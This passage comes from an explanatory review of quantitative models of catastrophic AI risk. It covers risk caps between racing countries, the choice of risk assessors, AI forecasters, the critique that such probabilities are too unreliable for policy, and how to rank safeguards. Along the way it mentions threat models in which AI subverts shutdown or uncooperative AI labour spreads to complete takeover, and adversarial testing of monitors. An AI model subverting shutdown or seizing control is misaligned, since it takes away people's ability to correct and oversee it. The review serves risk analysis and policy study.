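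*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the 75% and 40% figures to calibrate a model of two competing countries. In this model, if the trailing country keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most in the late, dangerous stages, which gives the trailing country time to become highly capable too. The probability of a catastrophe that starts with the leader falls from 67% to 49%, but the probability of one that starts with the trailing country rises from 13% to 47%. A different rule, which limits capability research to 5% of the leader's computing power and reserves 25% for safety, lowers the global probability to 41%.

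Gan describes these inputs as illustrative, so the results show how a cap could backfire but not by how much. AI Futures Project partly anticipates the problem. It suggests setting the limit at a level the United States could achieve alone and relaxing it if China accelerates.

The choice of assessors could matter as much as anything the company does. Suppose three assessors with equal weights estimate monthly risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 3%. The average is 1.1%, which exceeds the cap. If the government replaces the third assessor with one who estimates 0.9%, the average falls to 0.4%. The paper predicts that companies will pressure the assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it dislikes.

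Experience would not quickly show which assessor was right. If three companies operate for a year, the chance of no catastrophe is about 70% if each has a monthly risk of 1%, and 96% if each has a monthly risk of 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe would therefore favor the lower estimate only slightly.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using AI systems as the forecasters. A public or outside body would build several of them on frontier models and let them read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each would forecast the probability of specific dangerous events over periods of 1 to 12 months if research continued as planned, and high probabilities would trigger regulation. These systems could produce forecasts faster than people and consider more evidence. However, as with SaferAI's use of an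 LLM, they might share the flaws of the systems they assess.

### The objection that such figures are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. In their view, a liberal democracy that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to people who can reasonably disagree. A forecaster could justify it with evidence from similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor believe forecasts of existential risk from AI have none of these.

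Their comparison with asteroids explains the first two. Nobody has observed an impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often large ones should occur. For AI, the proposed comparisons include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which reveal little about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. The outcome also depends on technological progress and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

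A forecaster's good record doesn't show that their probabilities for rare events are accurate, because ordinary scores barely penalize overestimating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the two would need to make around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The same score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the upper end of their range.

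They also note that no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. The two 1% values used above to correct Gomez's figure were guesses, and they determined nearly the whole answer.

When a guess is expressed as a number, people may interpret it very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They object to using such forecasts for public policy and would prefer policies that are useful across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one. They accept the forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions, and they think governments can use forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as effects on the labour market.

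Supporters of quantitative models reply that explicit assumptions can be audited. The six-path preprint lists every input, so a reader can assume that the safeguards fail together and see the total rise from 12% to as much as 38%, which a verbal rating of "low" would not allow. But an audit can establish only where an input came from and whether the result follows from it. An auditor can find that Gomez chose the steepness of her curve, but will still not know the right value. Publishing the assumptions therefore explains how an estimate was reached but provides no evidence that the assumptions are correct.

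*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues instead that decision-makers often have no better information. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on, and risk managers regularly use imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement. Choosing to do nothing also depends on some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about likelihood made without past cases.

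They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks AI developers are putting everyone else at risk could place the burden on the developers instead. Better estimates would not settle this disagreement. But the objection is a strong argument against a legal cap of 1% a month, because companies could lose the right to operate over a difference between 0.8% and 1.2% that nobody can measure.

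### Rankings and the choice of what to measure

Many decisions can be made without knowing the overall level of risk. For example, a developer with a fixed safety budget mainly needs to know which improvement would reduce the risk most. In Gomez's model, a larger reduction in D − R always produces a lower probability, so the model's ranking of safeguards depends on her weights but not on the steepness or threshold.

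The six-path model can also be used to compare safeguards. Lowering the failure rate of compute controls by 10 percentage points reduces the total probability of losing control by 1.4 points. The same improvement in alignment techniques reduces it by 1.3 points, and in international governance by 0.8 points. If all six threats are half as likely as estimated, each reduction is halved and the order stays the same.

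An error that affects only part of the model can change how the safeguards rank. If only the threat of subverted shutdown is half as likely as assumed, compute controls contribute 1.2 points and fall behind alignment techniques. International governance remains last of the three in both cases. A modeller should therefore rank the safeguards under several plausible structures, including ones in which they fail together, and rely only on differences that appear in all of them.

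Models can also help researchers decide what to measure next. A measurement is useful for a decision if its result could change that decision. Suppose a company will deploy a system only if its estimated risk is below 1%. If varying one input across its plausible range moves the estimate between 0.2% and 0.6%, measuring that input more precisely can't affect the choice. If varying another input moves the estimate between 0.3% and 4%, measuring that one is more useful, even if its plausible range is narrower.

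In EleutherAI's equations, raising self-propagation from 1 to 1.04 turns a stable minority of uncooperative labour into a complete takeover. An experiment that could distinguish the two values would be useful to anyone who finds the equations plausible, even if they don't trust the 65% probability of a high-risk path.

In SaferAI's ransomware model, the estimated damage depended much more on an AI system's BountyBench score than on its Cybench score, probably because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic, so the experts could learn more from them. Before paying for a thousand adversarial trials of a monitor, a developer could ask its experts how much each possible result would change their estimate of the probability of losing control. If even the worst result would hardly change it, the money would be better spent on a different test.
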